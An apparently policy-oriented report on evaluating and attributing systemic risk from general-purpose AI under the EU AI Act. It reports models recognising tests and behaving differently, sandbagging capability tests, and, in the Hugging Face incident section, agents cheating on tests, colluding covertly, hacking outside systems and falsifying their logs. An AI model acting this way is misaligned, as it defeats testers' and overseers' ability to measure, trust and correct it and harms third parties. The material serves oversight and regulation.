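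Testers who read a model's written reasoning can detect only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript. *The Evaluation Differential* also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert behaviour reduced that behaviour in tests but made the models better at recognising their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

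Suppose the model recognises 200 of the 300 runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 runs are informative about real use, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 3%. If the model recognises every run, the test provides no bound. Testers don't know how many runs the model recognises, so they can't simply correct the figure.

A model might recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly. The Code counts this as deception and requires providers to minimise the risk of it. More realistic tests help, and access to the model's internal workings may help too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and it behaved in the test as it did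 with real users. However, the researchers had created the hidden behaviour themselves, which made their task easier than finding behaviour nobody knows about. The same article mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision is defensible when testers have no way to correct for recognition.

### What an average hides

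The gap of 14 to 37 points between average and worst-case scores, mentioned earlier, comes from the Systemic Risk Index by Emmerson and colleagues. The index has 1,188 test items, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. The researchers paraphrased each request, made it more or less formal, reframed it, or asked the model to reconsider its first answer. They also placed the request in a simulated work setting, with background documents, an earlier conversation and some pressure to complete the task. They left the original wording out of the final score because it might have been in the models' training data.

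The work setting raised some scores and lowered others, sometimes considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 on the original wording to 52 in the work setting, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. A provider that tested only with bare questions could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about its model.

The average score gives equal weight to the reworded requests and the work setting. Emmerson and colleagues calculate the worst-case score by averaging the lowest result for each item. The drop varies widely between models, as these five of the 18 show.

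| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have almost the same average score, but their worst-case scores are more than 14 points apart. To see how this can happen, suppose two models are each given 100 harmful requests, each worded in five ways. Model A gives a dangerous answer to all five versions of the same five requests and refuses the rest. Model B has a 5% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each version of each request. Both score 95 on average. In the worst case, model A still scores 95, but model B scores about 77 (0.95⁵) because it gives a dangerous answer to at least one version of about 23 requests.

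Even the worst-case score understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because such an attacker would try far more than five versions. The score also depends on how many versions the testers write. With 50 versions instead of five, model B would score about 8. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same set of versions.

Some of the difference may also come from the rewording. In a blind check of 96 rewritten items, a human rater judged that 83% tested the same harm as the original. The figure was only 67% for harmful manipulation, so some of the low scores may be for requests that differ from the intended ones.

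Combining propensity with capability also requires choosing how much weight to give each. The index lets users calculate a score of s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability, and w is the weight given to capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, and another has 70 and 20. The first model looks safer when w = 0, scoring 90 to the second's 70, but the second looks safer when w = 0.5, scoring about 75 to the first's 60. Test results can't determine the right weight, because that depends on how much more damage a capable model does when its safeguards fail.

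Emmerson and colleagues do not claim that the index fully measures systemic risk or legal compliance. In a survey of 21 people who tried it, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. A provider that reports an average to the AI Office should expect similar misunderstandings, and would do better to add the worst cases and the number of attempts they came from.

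### Benchmarks for classifying models

Benchmarks could also help decide which models should have systemic-risk duties, a decision that now depends mainly on training compute. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on such questions. According to AI Watch (2025), this work informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. The studies give the experts' opinions and do not represent the Commission's position.

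Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose to measure capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a weighted average can capture most of the differences between models. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weights that preserve as much of the variation as possible. In the earlier research they build on, three such scores accounted for 97% of the variation in benchmark results.

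Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on more than 30 models and four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics and programming. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as high as a reference model. They used GPT-4o as an example but left the choice of reference model to the regulator. A model that did badly on individual benchmarks would not have to be tested on the rest, which would save effort.

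This is closer to what the Act means by capability than a count of training operations, but it needs constant maintenance. They regard a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected that their programming benchmark was already saturated by May 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. A provider also has a reason to make its model score badly, since a low score would spare it the systemic-risk duties. One defence they suggest is keeping some test questions secret.

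A general capability score doesn't measure risk. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can be less capable than the leading models and still tend to assist with cyber-attacks. He therefore proposes a dual trigger, in which classification would depend on capability and on safety benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour. To limit the cost, all general-purpose models would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis would then take the expensive safety tests.

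The second trigger addresses a gap, but the tests it needs are not ready. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature, but thinks those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Existing safety benchmarks also focus more on offensive or biased content than on the misuse the Code addresses. The trigger also faces a legal difficulty, because a weaker model that failed a safety benchmark would still qualify only if the Commission found its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models.

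### How much testing is proportionate?

Better tests usually cost more, and EU law limits how much a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applies these three conditions to model evaluations. Half of its 22 authors work for the AI Office or the JRC. According to Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity and the article does not commit the AI Office.

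A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't.
- Specific: it measures something that matters in the risk scenario, such as a step in an attack.
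- Rigorous: it follows measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as any intrusion into the provider's business, such as giving testers access to sensitive parts of the model. If two tests are equally informative but one takes a week and the other takes three, the regulator can require only the shorter one. The regulator can also require a less informative test that takes one day, because no less burdensome test is as informative.

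The balancing step is to choose among the remaining tests. A higher estimated risk, or less confidence in the estimate, justifies a heavier burden on the provider. The provider's size also matters, as does whether it caused its own constraints. By this reasoning, a provider that announced a launch date two weeks away would have little basis for objecting that a three-week test would delay the launch.

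Mougan and colleagues illustrate the approach with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What the model faces | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Short pieces of code in which testers have planted flaws | Failure is informative, success only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to those of security experts, with tasks from different parts of an attack | Gradual progress, and where the model fails | Higher, because testers must connect several systems |
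| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | Results with greater statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

None of the three tests makes another unnecessary, because each provides some level of information with fewer resources than the others would need. A regulator might therefore begin with HonestCyberEval and require the more demanding tests only if the results were unclear or pointed to a higher risk. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their risk estimate, which is how Mougan and colleagues reconcile proportionality with the precautionary principle.

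Starting with short, simple tests makes sense, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when testers point to the code is unlikely to find one unaided. But the procedure stops when scores are low, and poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance can also produce low scores. A mistake in the first test would then prevent the later tests that could have revealed it. Even in a short first test, testers therefore need to elicit the model properly and check for deliberate underperformance. Vanschoren's two-stage proposal has the same weakness.

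The three conditions rule out wasteful tests but do not determine how much testing is enough. Mougan and colleagues leave open the minimum information a test must provide, how to establish that two tests are equally informative, and how to weigh information against burden. They conclude that the final choice requires a normative judgement informed by science.

If an automated run costs EUR 5, going from 300 clean runs to 3,000 costs another EUR 13,500 and lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford this, so cost is a poor reason to stop at 300. Three million runs would cost EUR 15 million, and if the prompts were unlike real use, the much lower bound would still not apply to real users or attackers. Beyond a few thousand runs, most providers would probably learn more by spending the money on realistic settings and skilled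 attackers. Those tests need scarce experts and weeks of work, so they are the main area where proportionality limits what the AI Office can ask for.

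## How can harm be attributed to a model?

Once a model is on the market, its provider can compare its risk estimates with the harm that actually occurs, but only if it can tell which harm the model caused. Suppose a gang encrypts a hospital's patient records, demands a ransom, and turns out to have written part of its software with a chatbot. Attributing this harm involves three separate questions:

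- Do models of this kind raise the rate of ransom attacks? Answering this takes data on many attacks, including some from before the models existed.
- Did this model cause this attack? Investigators need records of what the gang did, and must judge whether it would have succeeded anyway.
- Who in the value chain contributed? Besides the gang, candidates include the model's provider, the company that built the chatbot, and the hospital, if it had failed to install a security update.

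The answers can differ. Models may have doubled the number of ransom attacks even though this gang could easily have written its software without help. Or the model may have been essential to this gang without visibly changing the overall rate of attacks.

The Code by Samwald and colleagues requires a provider to report a serious incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, even without proof of causation. To estimate a risk, the provider also needs to know how much harm would have occurred without the model.

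### Baseline and attributable fraction

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, call this the counterfactual and estimate it from people or periods without the exposure. Their estimate serves as the baseline. If R1 is the rate of a harm with the model and R0 the rate without it, the share of the harm due to the model is the attributable fraction:

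(R1 − R0) / R1

In the invented extortion example used earlier, criminals carried out 10 successful attacks a year without the model and 30 with it. The fraction is (30 − 10) / 30, or about 0.67, so the model accounts for two attacks in three. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio R1/R0. A model that doubles the rate of a harm has a fraction of 0.5, and one that multiplies it by ten has a fraction of 0.9.

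The fraction describes a group of attacks and does not identify which of them the model caused. If investigators know only that an attack belongs to the group, 0.67 is a reasonable first estimate of the probability that the model caused it. The fraction is also a net figure, so it understates the share of attacks the model caused if the model also prevented some. Suppose defenders use the same model to prevent 4 of the 10 attacks that would have happened without it. Then only 6 of the 30 actual attacks would have happened anyway, and the model caused the other 24, or 0.8 of the total.

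The share of harm attributed to a model depends on what people are assumed to use without it. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 10% with a model that anyone can already download, and 12% with a new model. The new model's attributable fraction is 0.58 when compared with the internet alone, which measures AI's total contribution, and 0.17 when compared with the existing model, which measures what this release adds.

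Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an existing model as the baseline. Reflection, an AI developer, asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its new model, Beam, or the openly available Kimi K3, without telling them which they had. The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But the comparison was the right one for deciding whether to release Beam, because novices could already use Kimi K3. Article 3(65) also uses less advanced models as the baseline for deciding whether a risk is systemic, on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

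However, a baseline that moves up with every release can hide a large total increase. If five successive models each make success 20% more likely than the one before, each provider can truthfully report a fraction of 0.17. Together, the five models multiply the success rate by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), which gives a fraction of 0.6. A provider should therefore report both comparisons. Its acceptance criteria separately determine whether it may accept a risk because competitors' models already pose it.

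### A trial with 153 novices

Random assignment gives the most reliable baseline because, apart from access to the model, the groups then differ only by chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

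Participants worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

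The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −0.27 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| A "typical" task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.29 |

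The −0.27 is very weak evidence that the models prevented some successes, because two more successes in the model group would have made it positive. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that at those rates such a trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

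Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the data from all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, meaning one they had not planned in advance. It suggests that access to the models makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The attributable fraction is then 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29, so about 29 out of 100 successes by people with a model would not have happened without it. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which gives fractions from −0.35 to 0.62. This interval includes 1, which means no effect, although the estimated probability of a positive effect is about 85%.

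There were other signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

### Why task success is not harm

These tasks cover only part of what a biological attack requires. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did not combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than it would be in real work. An attacker would also need a dangerous virus, a way to spread it, and the intention to do so. In a risk model, the factor of 1.4 applies to one or two steps. If an AI model changed nothing else, the expected number of attacks would rise by the same factor, but the trial did not measure the baseline. An AI model could also lead more people to attempt an attack,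 which cannot be detected in a trial that recruits and pays its participants.

The result also doesn't apply to the models of 2026. Participants started with the models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the sixth or seventh week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models, the tools built on them and people's skill in using them all keep improving.

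*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares the trial with a 2026 study of eight sets of biological tasks done entirely on a computer. In that study, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review attributes the difference between the two studies to the kind of task, since digital analysis requires no manual skill, though newer models could also explain it. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. A provider that applied the figure of 1.4 to a trained attacker with a 2026 model would therefore be extrapolating to both a more skilled user and a newer model. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, which should provide a more relevant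 baseline.

### An attack that left records

Trials estimate how often a model changes the outcome, but to attribute a single event, investigators need records. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data, left unusually many. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system of autonomous AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not say in the disclosure whose agents they were.

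Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. At OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July led staff to agents taking part in the company's own tests of cyber capabilities. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

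On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

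This is strong evidence of what happened, but the investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only the shorter period.) OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Because there was too much material for humans to read in the time available, they also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

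Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. A log that a model can alter is weak evidence about that model, which made the log at Hugging Face more important.

Establishing that the agents carried out the attack did not explain why they did it. OpenAI identifies four contributing patterns: cheating to get a better test score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It suggests that training may have reinforced the cheating. Testing such an explanation requires removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and read complete transcripts. For the most thorough investigations,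 METR proposes leaving out parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

Several parties contributed to the harm. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and failed to isolate its agents. Another company's software and Hugging Face's own systems contained undiscovered flaws, and some Hugging Face users' credentials were publicly available online. The test's design also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

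The attributable fraction cannot divide responsibility among these parties. If the attack needed both the failed isolation and the flaws at Hugging Face, removing either would have prevented it. Each then has an attributable fraction of 100%, and together they add up to 200%. Dividing responsibility requires rules about who should have done what, and under the AI Act the provider must assess and mitigate a model's risks.

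### Small effects on millions of people

When a chatbot slightly distorts what its users believe about a political question, it leaves no evidence comparable to the date, victim and log of the attack on Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the policy institute Interface, who points out that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Labelling chatbots as AI therefore does not remove the problem, and users may not notice that their views have changed.

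For such harms, exposure depends on how many people use the model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the JRC's external studies, defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Its main concern is bias, such as a tendency to favour one side of a political debate or to repeat gender stereotypes. Each conversation has little effect, but a widely used model could gradually shift what a whole society believes. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues think these harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities but "almost certainly materialising right now".

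Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model report how many people send it more than a set number of requests in a given period, such as a month. This is easy for a chatbot with registered users, but harder when other companies reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. The API's operator may count a company serving a million customers as one user, so the researchers would also collect figures from the companies that run the customer-facing products. They reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using, and download counts because these do not show how many people use a model.

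This definition leaves out people who read AI-generated articles or see AI-selected posts. Including them would count almost every internet user as reached by the major models, which would make the figure useless for classification. But a campaign of false messages mainly affects people who never use the model, so reach as defined here can miss most of the exposure to harmful manipulation.

Reach also measures exposure, not effect. Suppose a model has 20 million users in the EU and its bias changes the opinion of one in a thousand. Those 20,000 people could decide a close vote, but none of them could prove that the model changed their mind. The effect is hard to detect statistically, too. If support for a policy is 50% among non-users and 50.1% among users, researchers would need to survey almost 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual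 5% significance level.

### Methods from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long studied exposures, such as air pollution, that slightly raise the risk for many people. Their methods apply to effects that are larger than the one above or that accumulate over years.

In a cohort study, researchers follow people with and without the exposure and compare their outcomes. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users come to believe a false claim about vaccines within a year, compared with 2% of non-users. If the chatbot caused the difference, the attributable fraction among users is (3 − 2) / 3, or 0.33. For the whole population, the fraction also depends on how many people use the chatbot. If 40% of adults use it, 2.4% of all adults come to believe the claim instead of 2%, and the fraction falls to 0.17.

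But users may differ from non-users in other ways. Suppose 4% of heavy social media users and 1% of everyone else come to believe the claim, whether or not they use the chatbot. If two-thirds of the chatbot's users are heavy social media users, but only one-third of non-users are, then 3% of users and 2% of non-users will again believe the claim, although the chatbot has no effect. Epidemiologists call this confounding. They can correct for social media use if they have measured it, but not for differences they do not know about.

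A natural experiment reduces this problem by using an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a provider might launch a chatbot in one member state a year before launching it in a similar neighbouring state. If belief in the false claim rises by 0.6 percentage points in the first state and by 0.3 in the second over that year, the chatbot accounts for the other 0.3 points, provided that the trends would otherwise have been the same. Short interruptions are less informative because, for example, a two-day outage does not undo beliefs formed over a year.

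Researchers can also check whether the response rises with the dose. If people who use a chatbot for two hours a day believe more false claims about vaccines than those who use it for ten minutes, that supports a causal explanation. The causation could still run the other way, if people who already distrust vaccines spend more time asking about them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, among novices who had language models, those who used them more did not clearly do better at growing cells. This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because novices who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

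Unlike epidemiologists studying pollution, providers can assign the exposure at random. A provider that has developed a less biased version of its model could give it to a random half of its users first, then compare the two groups' answers to survey questions a few months later. This would measure the effect of the bias directly, without exposing anybody to more of it than before. It would still miss any effect that users pass on to other people.

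Several providers' models may share the same bias, and many people use more than one model. A study could therefore show that chatbots in general have changed public opinion without showing how much any one model contributed. The Act's duties apply to each provider and model separately, so a provider might not be able to base its own risk estimate on even a convincing study.

### Monitoring a model in use

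Providers hold most of the data that such studies require. Measure 3.5 of the Code commits them to post-market monitoring, collecting information about a model from its release until they withdraw it. They use the results to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating. The Code by Samwald and colleagues lists example methods, which contribute to attribution in different ways.

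| Method | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and metadata, analysed in ways that protect privacy | Who is exposed, and how much | What users do afterwards |
| Watermarks in the model's output | Which model produced a text or image | Output from which somebody has removed the mark |
| Searches of known malware, public forums and social media | Misuse outside the provider's own services | Misuse that stays private |
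| User feedback and anonymous reports | Harms that people notice | Gradual changes in belief |

Providers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and, in most cases, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. Evaluators can then check, for example, whether a model has a political bias that the provider has not reported.

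The AI Office has encouraged signatories to make more use of usage data. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office presented the subject to them on 17 July 2026 and explained that information about real-world use can complement pre-release tests. For example, testers have to guess how often users will connect a model to a company's email system, whereas a provider can estimate this from logs. But usage data covers only what people ask a model and how it replies, so the provider needs information from the victim, the bank or the police to learn whether a fraudulent message led to a theft.

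### Incidents, near misses and who reports them

Incident reports can supply some of this missing information. Signatories to the Code must search police reports, news coverage and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and tell users and other companies how to report them. They then have a fixed time to send the AI Office an initial report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
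- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights

The initial report covers the harm and the chain of events as far as the provider knows them. A root cause analysis can follow, but no more than 60 days after the provider resolves the incident.

Each deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. For the attack on Hugging Face, the five-day period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, although the attack had begun on 11 July. A provider that is slow to attribute an incident can therefore report it late without missing a deadline.

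The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It sets no deadline for reporting near misses on their own, but providers must consider them when they identify risks, and a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report. Because near misses are more frequent than serious incidents, they are useful for estimating how often serious incidents will happen. If there is about one serious incident for every 100 near misses, 50 near misses a year would imply about one serious incident every two years. Nobody knows this ratio for AI models yet, and it will change as models and safeguards change.

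Warning signs also have to reach the right people. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and that agents had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how extensive the messages were or what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. There was evidence of a growing risk before the attack, but nobody had included it in their risk estimates.

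The number of reported incidents depends on how hard people look for them. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found a small number of further cases in which its models had used exposed credentials for accounts on other services. If provider A has 10 incidents a year and detects 8, while provider B has 30 and detects 6, provider B looks safer in the statistics despite having three times as many incidents. Providers may also fear that openness will harm them. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

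The same bias can distort the attributable fraction. Suppose ten attacks of a certain kind happen every year, before and after a model's release. If the police record only five a year before the release and all ten afterwards, because publicity has made officers more alert, the formula gives (10 − 5) / 10, or 0.5, even though the model had no effect on the number of attacks. A database that contains only incidents involving AI doesn't even provide a baseline, because it leaves out attacks carried out without AI.

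For frequent harms, a provider can avoid much of this bias by reviewing a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. If reviewers find a seriously misleading answer about voting in 60 of 100,000 sampled conversations, the rate is about 0.06%, regardless of how much press coverage the subject has received. If a harm occurs once in 100 million conversations, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no cases, so the provider would have to rely on incident and near-miss reports despite their bias.

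## How is a risk judged acceptable?

Suppose a provider estimates from its tests and risk models that releasing a model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. No further test can show whether that risk is acceptable. A patient who hopes the model will speed up medical research may accept it, while someone who lives next to a likely target may not, even if both agree on the estimate.

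Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement. Science informs it by estimating what each option would cause, prevent and cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that even the form of a limit reflects an ethical view, though regulators and companies rarely state it. A limit on the expected number of deaths gives priority to total welfare. Fairness can instead require more protection for some people. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in schools, hospitals and prisons.

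### Limits in other fields

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits. For US aircraft, failures that prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

Between those two figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 falls in this range. Its operator would have to install a EUR 10,000 valve that halves the risk, but would not have to spend EUR 500 million to lower it by a hundredth. Because the disproportion has to be gross, the operator must also pay for some measures that cost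 a little more than they are worth. Critics call the test vague and say it can stifle innovation, but it gives operators a reason to keep improving once they have met the upper limit.

Many regulators also apply stricter limits to accidents that could kill more people at once. For example, a regulator might tolerate an accident with 10 deaths once in 10,000 years. If it considered only the average number of deaths, it would also tolerate an accident with 1,000 deaths once in a million years, since both average one death per thousand years. A regulator that considers one large disaster worse than many small accidents could require the frequency to fall with the square of the number of deaths. It would then tolerate an accident with 1,000 deaths only once in 100 million years.

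Authorities set very different limits on the yearly probability of an event that causes 1,000 deaths. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that a UK authority treats a probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. A Swiss authority uses a limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. The limits cover different activities, but they also show how much room for judgement remains when the harm is the same.

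Toxicologists usually set a limit for people by finding the highest dose that causes no observed harm in laboratory animals and dividing it by a safety factor, conventionally 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If the dose for rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Scientists can use a smaller factor when the data come from people, as they did for methylmercury.

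Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries, and that few seem to have calculated them from first principles. This copying may explain why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Some regulators looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Shipping regulators are among the few that systematically compared costs and benefits. They took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied it to ships. For AI, this method would leave out much of the benefit, because a scientific discovery made with a model may add little to the model provider's revenue.

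### What Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require

The Code's measures on acceptance contain no such number. Measure 4.1 (Samwald et al.) instead requires each signatory to describe and justify its own acceptance criteria in its Framework. For most systemic risks, these criteria are risk tiers. The signatory must define each tier in measurable terms, based at least on what a model can do. For example, "breaks into at least 30 of 100 simulated company networks without human help" would meet this requirement, but "can help with cyber-attacks" would not. The signatory may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures in the definition.

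At least one tier must be higher than the level the model has already reached. Otherwise, a provider whose model had reached the top tier would have no level set in advance at which to take further action.

The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. It must do the same for the overall risk, which can be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own. For example, four independent risks that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year together have a 3.9% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴).

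US rules for rocket launches show one way to limit the total risk from several dangers. Regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the sum of the old ones. AI providers can't add up risks when they measure one in euros and another in lost trust in elections, so they have to explain in words how they judge the total. They also need to set a stricter limit for each part if they divide a risk into more parts. If a provider splits cyber offence into ten scenarios and applies the old limit to each, it in effect allows ten times the risk.

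Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so it may have to stop training a model or stop using it internally. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. In the Model Report, it must explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

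Although the duty not to proceed is formally strict, its effect depends on how strict the acceptance criteria are, so a provider with a lax limit may never have to stop.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could set these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. A capability threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended company network on its own. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the expected damage from extortion in the EU by more than EUR 15 million a year. Koessler and colleagues compared the two approaches that year, when researchers had written very little on the subject.

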